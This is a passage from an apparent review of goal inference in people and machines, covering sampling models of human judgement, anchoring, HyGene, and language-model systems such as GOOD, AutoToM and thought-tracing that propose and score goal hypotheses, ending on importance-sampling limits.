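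Drawing more samples also takes time. Suppose a person gains a point for each right choice and loses one for each wrong choice, and that acting takes one second and each sample takes a fifth of a second. With one sample per choice, the person makes 50 choices a minute and earns 16.7 points on average. With three samples, this falls to 37.5 choices and 15 points. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best under this payoff unless a person can draw about ten or more samples in the time it takes to act. They guess that in most experiments people can draw close to ten in that time.

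A strategy is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computation, even if a slower strategy would be more accurate. A resource-rational person should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. The stakes correlated at 0.61 with the number of samples people appeared to use, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

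The argument is weaker for rare goals with serious consequences. In Russian roulette, a person who imagines one outcome at random overlooks the bullet five times out of six. Similarly, an onlooker who thinks of a single goal for a stranger on a ladder will usually overlook burglary. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might compensate by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea and proposes that, when time is limited, it may be rational for extreme events to come to mind easily.

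The calculations also assume that each sample is an exact draw from the posterior, though Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one may take a lot of computation. In an open-ended goal space, most of the difficulty lies in that computation. Their argument can explain why an observer stops after thinking of "song", but not how the observer thought of it.

### Searching from a starting point

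To explain how people produce the samples, Dasgupta and colleagues model thinking as a short run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject each new hypothesis. The search starts with a hypothesis mentioned in the question, or with one drawn from the prior if the question mentions none. Each proposal is usually similar to the current hypothesis. When the run ends, the person judges how probable each hypothesis is by the share of steps the search spent on it.

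The search compares only two hypotheses at a time, so it never has to add up the probabilities of all of them. With unlimited steps it gives the exact posterior, but if it stops early, the result depends on where it started.

This dependence on the starting point could explain anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 gave lower guesses. If people start from the number on the wheel and adjust their guess in small steps, a short search ends too close to that number.

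The model also explains why people judge a category's probability differently when a question "unpacks" it into examples. Suppose someone in a kitchen is making tea with probability 0.6, a sandwich with probability 0.3 and mulled wine with probability 0.1. The probability of a hot drink is 0.7, whichever drinks the question mentions. Suppose also that the search starts at the drink mentioned and proposes each of the other two options half the time. If it starts at tea, it moves to the sandwich on its first step with probability 0.25, because a sandwich is half as probable as tea and the search accepts that proposal only half the time. If it starts at mulled wine, the probability is 0.5, because the search always accepts a more probable option. Mentioning mulled wine therefore makes a short search spend less time on hot drinks. Mentioning tea makes it spend more, because the search is then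 certain to include the most probable drink.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with scenes instead of goals. Participants learned that a scene contained a pillow, for example, and estimated the probability that it also contained something beginning with A. Some questions included likely examples (an armchair, an alarm clock or an apple), some included unlikely ones (an arch, an airplane or artichokes), and some included none.

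| Experiment | People | Likely examples raised estimates | Unlikely examples lowered estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds to answer | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Same examples with different scenes | 180 | No | Yes |
| 5 seconds to answer | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| Remembering three digits while answering | 69 | Yes | Yes |

The second experiment showed that the effect depends on the scene. "Bucket" and "bread" lowered estimates when the scene contained a pillow but not when it contained a faucet.

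The model also predicts that both effects should grow when people have less time or attention, because they draw fewer samples. The experiments only partly supported this. In the five-second experiment, faster answers showed a larger rise from likely examples but no larger drop from unlikely ones. Remembering digits increased the drop, compared with the first experiment, but not the rise. The best-fitting number of samples fell from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 with less time and 110 with the digits. But the researchers also refitted the number of hidden objects that people supposedly imagined, which fell from six to three and then two, so the fitted numbers of samples don't reliably show how much less people sampled.

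### Retrieving hypotheses from memory

An older kind of theory says that people remember hypotheses instead of searching for them. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, introduced a model of this kind, HyGene. In this model, what a person observes acts as a cue that brings hypotheses back from long-term memory. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, limits how many of them the person can consider. The person then judges a hypothesis by comparing it with the alternatives that came to mind:

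judged probability of H = strength of H / (strength of H + strength of the alternatives considered)

Suppose a neighbour's ladder is evidence for three possible goals, with these strengths: 4 for clearing the gutters, 2 for picking apples and 2 for fetching a ball. An onlooker who thinks of all three gives clearing the gutters a probability of 0.5, but one who forgets the ball gives it a probability of 0.67. Forgetting alternatives makes people overconfident, and when they judge hypotheses separately, their probabilities can add up to more than one.

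In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (2011), Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues tested this by distracting people. In two experiments, distraction during the judgement increased the amount by which the summed probabilities of the parts exceeded the probability of the whole, as HyGene predicts. In a third, distracting people while they learned the information raised their later judgements, which HyGene had not predicted. The number of hypotheses people generated accounted for the whole effect, so the experiment still links forgetting to overconfidence.

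People plausibly retrieve hypotheses from memory when the goal is familiar. *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* reports that which diagnoses physicians thought of, and in what order, depended on the symptoms and how common each disease was. Retrieval also suits Block Words, since participants already knew the words. Dasgupta and colleagues object that people can think of combinations they have never encountered, which they can't retrieve from memory of past cases. A cook who improvises a dish from leftovers has a goal of this kind.

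How valuable an option is may also affect whether it comes to mind, along with probability and past experience. In a 2019 review, *How We Know What Not to Think*, Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argue that, by default, people consider possible actions that are both likely and generally valuable. They suggest that this habit comes from decision-making, where ignoring bad options saves time, and carries over into other kinds of thought. If it extends to other people's goals, observers would be slow to think of harmful or pointless ones, even when those goals fit the behaviour well. This would work against a tendency to imagine extreme events.

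### What people use to judge goals

People often infer goals without trying to. Ran Hassin, Henk Aarts and Melissa Ferguson reported in 2005 that people who merely read descriptions of behaviour inferred the implied goals. But most experiments on how people judge goals ask participants for a judgement and supply the possible goals.

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) tested how two kinds of evidence other than actions affect people's judgements about goals: pauses, and whether a goal is achievable. For example, a person who pauses outside a locked conference room may want to go in, while one who walks past is probably heading for the lounge. The study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze. The analysis covered 95 people, who first tried to solve puzzles themselves, some of them impossible, and then judged which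 of two positions another player was pushing a box towards.

Before seeing any moves, participants chose the achievable goal over the impossible one 61% of the time. Difficulty seems to explain this preference. When one goal was easy, people favoured it about equally whether the other was hard or impossible. The researchers captured these judgements with a simple prior. Each goal has a difficulty score, which is the length of its shortest solution plus 5, and an impossible goal counts as a 26-step one. The prior probability of goal A is then

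P(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

The prior gives a 5-step goal a probability of 0.67 when the alternative is a 15-step goal, and 0.76 when the alternative is impossible. Across 20 maps, it correlated with people's answers at 0.91.

People's actions affected observers' judgements far more than whether the goals were achievable. A move towards the impossible goal cut observers' average confidence in the achievable one from 0.56 to 0.24, and a move towards the achievable goal raised it from 0.56 to 0.81. Once observers had seen an informative move, whether the goals were achievable made no detectable difference.

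Pauses had a smaller effect. On maps with one easy and one harder goal, confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a quick move, but only to 0.75 after a slow one. In the puzzle-solving phase, participants had spent an average of 2.8 seconds thinking when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard, so a long pause was evidence of a hard goal. On other maps, a pause could mean that the player was choosing between two good routes to the same goal. Pauses hardly changed people's judgements on these maps. Confidence in the goal with one good route was 0.58 after a quick move and 0.56 after a slow one. Observers lost little by ignoring this cue, because the participants' thinking times had differed by less than a second.

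The model that matched people best overall combined the difficulty prior with a planner that works out its moves as it goes. A planner that finds the best complete solution in advance did much worse. Adding thinking times improved the model on maps with an easy goal but made it worse on the others.

### Plans that are easy to predict

An observer who can't think of every possible goal may also miss some of the possible plans. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot that has to collect three parts of a key before it can open the orange or the green door. The robot collects parts that would fit the orange key, but takes a longer route than necessary. Full inverse planning treats the wasted steps as evidence against the orange door and rates the green door as the more likely goal. People often still think the robot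 is heading for the orange door, perhaps because they don't notice the shorter route.

Nakahashi and Yamada's plan-predictability model favours plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far, meaning those with little left to do. It therefore penalises the agent less for missing a shortcut. They tested the model against the judgements of 47 people, who watched an agent collect coloured parts and rated four items it might be building. Across nine tasks, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning.

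Full inverse planning fitted people's ratings less well when the agent had more types of part left to collect (a correlation of −0.71 across the nine tasks). The plan-predictability model's fit showed no such decline, although some participants' ratings were closer to full inverse planning.

Nakahashi and Yamada chose tasks on which the two models disagreed about the most likely item. This is a good way to tell the models apart, but it makes full inverse planning look worse than it would on typical tasks. Their model still adds up every possible plan for each goal. It describes a bias people might have if they considered only a few plans, but does not simulate how they find those plans.

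Participants in this experiment had four candidate items, and those in the Sokoban study had two candidate goals, so neither study shows how people come up with a goal. *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models* (Bonawitz and Griffiths, 2010) addresses the need to separate generating a hypothesis from evaluating it.

### Sampling or heuristics?

Supporters of sampling theories see many human errors as by-products of a sound method that people stop early. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei are more sceptical. They point out that the impressive predictions about cakes and other everyday events are averages over many people, and they propose an alternative in which each person uses a simple heuristic and knows only a few cases. Vul and colleagues quote them as saying that a theory with 20 samples per person would have been essentially the Bayesian account, but that one with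 two samples is a different theory. Vul and colleagues reply that taking two samples, or even one, can be the best policy when thinking takes time. They also call acting on one sample a heuristic, so the disagreement is partly about why people use such shortcuts, and less about whether they do.

A more serious objection is that sampling models are flexible enough to fit almost any error. A modeller can choose the number of samples, the starting point and the way one hypothesis leads to the next. Dasgupta and colleagues chose their type of search partly because it reproduces seven known biases, so reproducing them is weak evidence for it. Their 230 samples are not directly comparable with Vul and colleagues' one or two, because a search can visit the same hypothesis many times and may need many steps to produce one independent draw. Still, unless researchers can measure the number of samples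 separately, they can explain a large error by assuming few samples and a small error by assuming many.

The theories differ in some of their predictions. HyGene implies that mentioning an example can only raise the judged probability of its category. A search can also lower it, as unlikely examples did in all four experiments. Simple anchoring does not easily explain why likely examples raise the judged probability. A chair is less probable than "anything beginning with C", so an estimate anchored on the chair should end up too low.

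Another test is to ask the same person twice. If people know only a few cases, their two guesses should share the same error however long they wait. If they draw new samples, the errors should become more independent as they forget the old ones. Vul and colleagues cite evidence for the second pattern, finding that two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time passes between them and when the person has a poorer working memory.

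If people search for hypotheses, time limits should matter too, because a longer search depends less on its starting point, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer however long a person has. In earlier experiments, Michael Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found that the effect of unpacking a category shrank when people had more time. The experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues only partly supported this.

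These tests used objects, diseases and quantities, but the same method would work for goals. Observers could watch someone start to cook and judge how likely it is that the person is making a hot drink. For half of the observers, the question would include "such as mulled wine". If people search from a starting point, this addition should lower their estimates. If they retrieve goals as HyGene describes, it should raise their estimates or leave them unchanged.

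## Language models as a source of goal hypotheses

The letter model in Block Words can complete a partial word, but it cannot suggest what someone boiling water might be cooking. A language model can, because it has learned from a lot of text about what people do and why. Given a description of someone putting water on to boil and taking out a tomato, it can propose "pasta with tomato sauce" or "tomato soup" without needing a list of dishes.

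In the propose-and-score design, a language model proposes goals in words, and a separate step scores each goal against what the person does or says. Some proposals can be poor because scoring can reject them, but it can't recover a goal that the model never proposed.

### Three kinds of scorer

Papers often call the scoring step "Bayesian inference" or "inverse planning", which can hide what actually produces the likelihoods. Three quite different things can do it:

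| Scorer | What it calculates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A planner | How much effort the observed actions would waste under each goal | A formal goal, and a model of the available actions and their costs |
| A geometric or control model | How well a movement matches the movement each goal calls for | Positions, and a way of moving towards each goal |
| A language model | A judgement of how likely the actions or words would be under each goal | A description in words |

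Suppose someone walks past the fridge to a cupboard, and one hypothesis is that they want milk. A planner compares their route with the shortest route to the milk and counts the wasted steps. A geometric model detects that the person is moving away from the fridge. A language model takes the text "walks past the fridge" and estimates how likely someone who wanted milk would be to do that.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses a planner to score programs that a language model proposes. *MindZero* uses a planner only in training, to reward a network for hypotheses that make the observed actions likely. A language model can score any description of a goal, including ones like "a quick Italian dinner" that a planner can't score until they have been translated into a formal goal. But nothing ensures that the language model's estimates reflect how much effort the actions take.

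### Role-playing the user

In conversation, the evidence consists of what the user says. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, present a system called GOOD, which works as follows:

1. Ask the user a question and read the reply.
2. For each goal on the list, tell a language model to role-play a person with that goal, and calculate how probable the user's reply would be.
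3. If none of the goals explains the reply well, ask a language model for new ones.
4. Remove goals that a language model considers irrelevant or unsafe, and goals that have been the least likely for several rounds.
5. Score the new list and act on the most likely goals.

Step 2 uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive word or part of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. If "something sweet" has probability 0.002 when the model plays someone who wants cocoa and 0.0001 when it plays someone who wants noodles, the reply favours cocoa over noodles by a factor of 20.

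GOOD decides when the list needs new goals by including an "unspecified goal", where the language model plays a person without being told what they want. Suppose the user asks for "something refreshing". The model gives this request a probability of 0.0002 if the goal is cocoa, 0.0001 if it is noodles and 0.001 if it is unspecified. The unspecified goal gives a higher probability because it allows for everything a person might want, including cold drinks. A goal that fits the request should give it a higher probability still, so if none does, the list is probably missing the user's goal.

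Ma and colleagues first tested the scorer alone. For multiple-choice questions with five answers each, they had a language model write four paraphrases of every answer. The 20 paraphrases served as goals, and the scorer had to find the goal that made the wording of the correct answer most probable. It picked a paraphrase of the correct answer 94.4% of the time with a small Llama 3 model and 88.3% with a larger one, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test mainly requires matching a sentence with its paraphrase, which is easier than working out what someone wants from a vague reply.

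They then tested the whole system, GOOD, as a grocery shopper with ten simulated customers and as a simulated household robot with five simulated users. One simpler version kept the list of goals but just asked a language model which was most likely. Another kept no list and acted on the conversation itself. Human raters scored GOOD significantly higher than the first version in both settings, but not significantly higher than the second. A language model judge preferred GOOD to the second version in the grocery test but not in the robot test. So careful scoring helped when the system used a list of goals, but it was less clear that the system needed the list.

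### Comparing goals in pairs

Role-play scoring needs the probability of each word, which isn't available from many commercial language models. The later version of GOOD by Ma and colleagues instead uses a language model to compare two sets of goals and pick the one that is more likely, given the conversation. The winner gets two points in its favour, and the loser gets two against it. If both are equally likely, each gets one point in its favour, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one against it. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has six points in its favour and two against, so its win rate is 6/8, or 0.75. The system acts on sets with a high win rate once it has made enough comparisons for the rate to be reliable.

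A win rate isn't a posterior probability, because a set that wins every comparison narrowly gets the same rate as one that wins them all easily, and the rates of competing sets don't add up to one. Comparing every pair among 20 sets would also take 190 judgements.

A test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows both the strength and the limit of this scorer. In one version, the candidates were paraphrases of the five given answers, so the list always included the right answer. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone.

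| How the system chooses | Right answer on the list | Language model makes the list |
|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates in pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Asks for the most likely candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asks for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answers from the full question, without a list | – | 37% |

Comparing answers in pairs was far better than the other methods when the right answer was certain to be on the list, but otherwise it did no better than answering directly. The results don't show how often the right answer was missing, so poor ranking may also have contributed to the weaker result.

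Ma and colleagues also tested complete systems on groceries, a household robot and two kinds of coding task. In each, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the systems without goal tracking, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is a lenient standard, because the best of several configurations can do well partly by luck. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised systems that didn't display any goals. Displaying goals is still useful in practice, since a user who sees "vanilla cake for 12" on GOOD's list can correct the number.

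### Choosing which mental states to model

Actions often depend on beliefs as well as goals. Someone who opens an empty cupboard may want biscuits and wrongly believe they are inside. An observer that considers only goals has trouble explaining this, but considering every possible belief as well multiplies the number of hypotheses.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about what a person wants, believes or will do next, and selects which mental states to include. A language model first extracts the situations, actions and statements from a description and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question. For each variable, it suggests a few possible values and discards the implausible ones. It then estimates each of the probabilities that link the variables, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. An ordinary Bayesian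 calculation combines these into a posterior.

Zhang and colleagues' method does not run a planner, although they call it inverse planning. The language model generates both the hypotheses and the probabilities, and the formula combines the probabilities correctly.

If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable or looks further back in time. It judges a set of variables by

utility = −H − α × number of mental variables

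H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one answer has probability 1 and 0.693 when two answers each have probability 0.5. The second term discourages unnecessary variables.

In one example, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It begins with two variables, what she observed and what she believes, and finds both answers equally likely. The utility is −0.693 − 0.04, or −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and takes her action into account, since someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly use damaged roses. If this raised the probability of "fresh" to 0.95, the utility would rise to about −0.26 and the search would stop.

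This rule selects variables by how certain they make the system, without measuring how well they explain what the person did. A set of variables that made the system certain of the wrong answer would also pass.

AutoToM nevertheless performed well. The first version averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, when the researchers asked GPT-4o directly. The gap was largest on MMToM-QA, whose questions are about what people in a household are looking for and where they think it is. AutoToM scored 75.5% on that benchmark and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. When the researchers chose the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating the choice reduced accuracy only slightly. The final version averaged 82.4%, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

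The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Keeping the implausible hypotheses left accuracy about the same but used 53% more text. Looking only at the last moment reduced accuracy. Always including the whole history also reduced it, perhaps because the history contained irrelevant events.

These results are weaker evidence about open-ended goals, because questions like the one about the florist come with answers to choose from. The system mainly has to propose values for the variables the question doesn't ask about. Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and can assign inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. A kitchen assistant would often face the second problem, because many of the possible goals would be variations on the same pasta dish.

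### Tracking hypotheses in text

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) applies the structure of a particle filter to text. Its algorithm, thought-tracing, follows one person through a story. It first infers what the person could see at each step, then keeps four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, each written as a short description.

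After each action, a language model updates the four descriptions and estimates how likely the action would be under each one. It picks from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", which worked better than using the model's word probabilities. If one or two hypotheses have most of the weight, the algorithm resamples. If the descriptions become too similar, it paraphrases them. The language model also writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses at each step, and a model that answers questions about the story is given these summaries along with the story.

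Several of these steps differ from those of an ordinary particle filter. The language model is given the latest action when it updates a hypothesis, and the same action then determines the hypothesis's weight. Open-ended SIPS corrects for this kind of double counting by dividing by the probability of the proposal, but thought-tracing doesn't. The six-option scale also limits how much a single action can change the odds between two hypotheses. If the lowest option counts as 10%, the limit is a factor of nine. If resampling removes "looking for a book", paraphrasing "looking for the remote control" doesn't bring it back.

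Kim and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, mostly with questions about beliefs. The method usually raised the overall scores, but did less well on the questions about goals in MMToM-QA. The table gives the percentage of these goal questions that each model answered correctly, with and without thought-tracing. "Step by step" means the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

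| Model | Alone | With tracing | Step by step | Step by step, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7 | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.8 |

Tracing lowered every model's score when the models didn't reason step by step. When they did, two models improved with tracing and two got worse. The 56.1 for GPT-4o may be a mistake, because it doesn't fit with the reported scores of 82.3 on belief questions and 56.0 on average over all questions.

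The models often mistook an object for the person's goal when the person kept coming across it without touching it. A planner would treat each further step of the search as evidence against that goal, because someone who wanted the object could have picked it up. The language models had the same information, but neither their proposals nor their weights reliably reflected it. Kim and colleagues suspect that describing everything the person saw may have drawn attention to the wrong objects.

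Those descriptions of what the person knew also accounted for most of the benefit elsewhere. Leaving them out lowered scores by up to 21 percentage points on three benchmarks, while giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered them by 0 to 9 points.

### Proposals from a language model, evidence from a joystick

The robot arm of Fu and colleagues also gets its proposals from a language model, in a fixed format such as Open(Oven), but its evidence comes from a joystick. The scorer compares the person's movement with the one the robot would make for each goal:

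P(joystick input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (cos + 1))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A higher β makes the weights change faster. The robot's movement for a goal comes from a short program written by a language model. If the robot has no suitable program, it assumes a straight line to the object.

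Suppose the arm is holding a sponge in a kitchen with an oven, a plate, a microwave and a coffee pot. The language model makes 20 proposals, of which ten are Open(Oven), six are Clean(Plate), three are Open(Microwave) and one is Pour(Coffee). The system drops the goal that came up only once and sets the starting weights from the other 19 proposals. The person then steers mostly towards the plate. If β is 2 and the person keeps steering in the same direction, the weights change as follows:

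| Goal | Proposals | Starting weight | Cosine | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open(Oven) | 10 | 0.53 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Clean(Plate) | 6 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Open(Microwave) | 3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The robot starts to help when a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, which happens here after the second update. It then mixes 10% of its own movement with 90% of the person's, so the person can easily overrule it. When the plate is clean, the language model proposes new goals, which might include putting the plate away. If the person had instead steered away from all three objects, every cosine would have been negative. The robot would have left the person in control, and the language model would have taken the mismatch into account when it next proposed goals.

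The scorer treats each update as new evidence, although a person who holds the joystick steady for a second gives much the same evidence repeatedly. In the example, each update multiplies the odds of the plate against the oven by nine. The system limits the resulting overconfidence by capping every weight at 0.95. The scorer also can't distinguish goals that begin with the same movement. If the person steers towards the microwave, they might want to open it or wipe it, and the starting weights largely determine which goal the robot infers.

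Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who used a joystick to do household tasks in three scenes. They compared it with plain joystick control and two assistants, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER also used a language model to guess the goal, but it committed to a single guess and carried out the task by itself. SAPS used a trained robot policy and required people to say their goal aloud.

In the first two scenes, the new system had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than either assistant, and it inferred goals more accurately than CASPER. Compared with plain joystick control, it reduced steering time but didn't make people faster or more successful overall, possibly in part because its assistance was light. Participants rated the new system and plain control about equally intuitive. All but one liked the new system best, and that one preferred plain control.

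The robot had no ready-made programs for the third scene, so people had to steer it through each task the first time. It then wrote programs based on their movements. By the third attempt, all tasks succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But people repeated the tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### When a separate scorer helps

The reason for separate scoring is clearest in the joystick study, where the language model proposes goals without seeing the joystick movements, so the scorer adds evidence that the proposals don't already reflect. Even when the language model has read about every action, a planner can add information by calculating how much effort those actions would waste if the person were pursuing each proposed goal. Without such a calculation, a language model may favour goals that merely mention the right objects.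 *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* describes a model that, when asked directly, cut 21 candidate towers to eight by favouring those that involved a block the builder had moved. That block had no prominent role in the builder's real goal.

Ying and colleagues' results also support using a planner, but o3 performed well without one, which suggests that reasoning at length may partly substitute for a planner.

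The case is weaker when the same language model proposes the goals, scores them and could have answered directly from the same text. Ghose and colleagues compared GOOD with plain language models in 967 simulated cooking sessions where the robot had no list of recipes:

| Method | Correct goal | First correct guess | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 56.4% | 41% of the way through | 13.1 |
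| Larger language model | 45.4% | 35% of the way through | 11.4 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 24% of the way through | 13.4 |

GOOD found the right dish earlier than the small model, but not noticeably more often, and it made no fewer mistakes. The comparison puts GOOD at a disadvantage because it infers goals only from what people say, and the simulated cooks revealed most of their intentions through actions. When the robot had the list of 30 recipes, GOOD made fewer mistakes than the language models (5.0 compared with 6.2) but identified the goal slightly less often.

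AutoToM shows that a scorer can help even if it adds no new evidence. Its advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from dividing a long problem into small judgements and leaving the arithmetic to a formula. This should help most when the answer depends on several linked facts, such as what someone saw, what they therefore believe and what they want. It should help less with a request like "something sweet", because there is little to divide.

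Separate scoring also takes more computation. With 20 goals on its list, the original GOOD makes up to 40 role-play calculations for each reply, because it scores the list before and after editing it. Long reasoning takes a lot of computation too. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning scored 69%, the same as o3-mini at its medium setting, while producing less than half as much text.

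These comparisons mostly involve language models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make the judgements well enough without being asked to break them down. They would still need a separate source of evidence for anything the text leaves out, such as the direction of a joystick. None of these studies gave the same proposed goals to all three kinds of scorer. Doing so would show how much of the difference between the systems comes from the scoring and how much from the goals the language model suggested.

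## Skewed and missing goal hypotheses

A language model that proposes goals may propose some too often and others too rarely, or it may fail to propose the person's goal at all. An observer can correct for the skew by taking into account how likely the model was to propose each goal, but no scoring method can recover a goal that was never proposed.

### One example with both faults

Suppose someone in a kitchen takes out a large pan and a bag of sugar. They could be making pasta, soup or jam, but a language model proposes pasta most of the time.

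| | Pasta | Soup | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the pan and sugar | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correct posterior | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Share of the model's proposals | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Result of weighting proposals by likelihood alone | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Jam is the most probable goal, but an observer who weights each proposal only by its likelihood will infer pasta, because this method uses each goal's share of the proposals in place of its prior.

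The observer can correct this with importance weights, multiplying each proposed goal's likelihood by its prior and dividing by its proposal probability. Each proposal of pasta then counts for 0.0625, each of soup for 0.4 and each of jam for 2.4. The model proposes pasta 16 times as often as jam, but each proposal of jam counts about 38 times as much, so on average the weighted totals have the right ratio.

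A single set of proposals can still be far from this average. A set of ten proposals contains no jam 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If eight are pasta and two are soup, the corrected weights give soup 0.62 and jam 0. If one of the two soup proposals had been jam instead, jam would get 0.73. The observer needs 59 proposals to have a 95% chance of including jam.

An observer who knows the priors can also merge the duplicates and score each goal once, multiplying its prior by its likelihood. How often the model proposed each goal then doesn't matter, but it still has to propose jam at least once.

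If the observer never thinks of jam, more evidence makes the error worse. Suppose the person does four more things, each with the same likelihoods as taking out the pan and sugar. The probability of soup rises to 0.95 if only pasta and soup are on the list, but it would be 0.006 if jam were there too. The observer becomes confident in soup because the evidence favours it over pasta, although neither explains the evidence well.

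### How many proposals the correction needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general result about how many samples importance weighting needs. The number depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the proposal distribution:

D = Σ target × ln(target / proposal)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the proposals less often include outcomes that are probable under the target. An accurate estimate requires roughly exp(D) samples: if the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much, considerably more than this is enough and considerably fewer is not. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) therefore gives the condition as a sample much larger than exp(D).

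In the kitchen example, D is 1.08 and exp(D) is about 3. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of about 1.5, or a factor of four in either direction. Another of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems gives a more useful number for estimating the probability of one particular goal. The required sample is then roughly one divided by the probability that the model proposes that goal, which gives 20 for jam. A goal that the model proposes one time in a thousand needs at least about a thousand proposals.

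The exponential matters most when goals have many parts. Suppose a goal consists of ten independent choices, each with the same three probabilities and skew as in the kitchen example. The divergences add up to 10.8, and the required number of proposals rises from about 3 to about 50,000.

It is also hard to tell from the proposals whether there are enough of them. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a sample will probably pass this check by the time it reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. The effective sample size can also mislead. It is 4.8 for the ten proposals that leave out jam and 1.8 for the ten that include it, so the worse sample has the higher value.

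They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. But they describe a case where this fails. If the proposals are spread evenly over a million outcomes and the target has half its probability on one of them, a thousand proposals will miss that outcome 99.9% of the time, and when they do, their weights will all be equal.

### Why language models rarely allow the correction

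The letter model in Block Words can supply the proposal probabilities that importance weights need, but a language model usually can't, because it proposes wordings and the same goal can be worded in many ways. For example, "make jam", "cook some strawberry preserve" and "use up the fruit by boiling it with sugar" may all describe the same goal. The probability of proposing that goal is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, which is usually impossible to compute because the wordings can't all be listed.

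Using the probability of each wording instead introduces a new error. Suppose the model has four wordings for "pasta" and one each for "soup" and "jam". If the observer gives every wording the full prior of its goal and divides by the probability of that wording, pasta counts four times and its posterior rises from 0.22 to 0.53. To avoid this, the observer would have to split each goal's prior among its wordings, which again requires knowing all the wordings.

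Even the probability of one wording may be unavailable or impractical to compute. Many commercial models don't provide it. If a model reasons in text before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it.

An observer can estimate how likely the model is to propose each goal by collecting many proposals, grouping those with the same meaning, and counting the proposals in each group. The estimates are poor for rare goals, and someone has to decide which descriptions count as the same goal. The observer also needs a prior that doesn't come from the same counts. Otherwise the prior reintroduces the model's skew, as it can in the joystick system of Fu and colleagues.

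### A test case that drops the correction

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies Bayesian methods to hypotheses in ordinary language and leaves out both the prior and the proposal probabilities. The hypotheses are rules for predicting data, such as "the label is 1 if the sum of the four numbers is even". One language model applies a rule to examples, and another is given the mistakes and rewrites the rule. The system keeps ten rules at a time.

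In one version, the system decides whether to accept a rewritten rule with a simplified Metropolis–Hastings step. The full acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

(likelihood ratio) × (prior ratio) × (proposal ratio)

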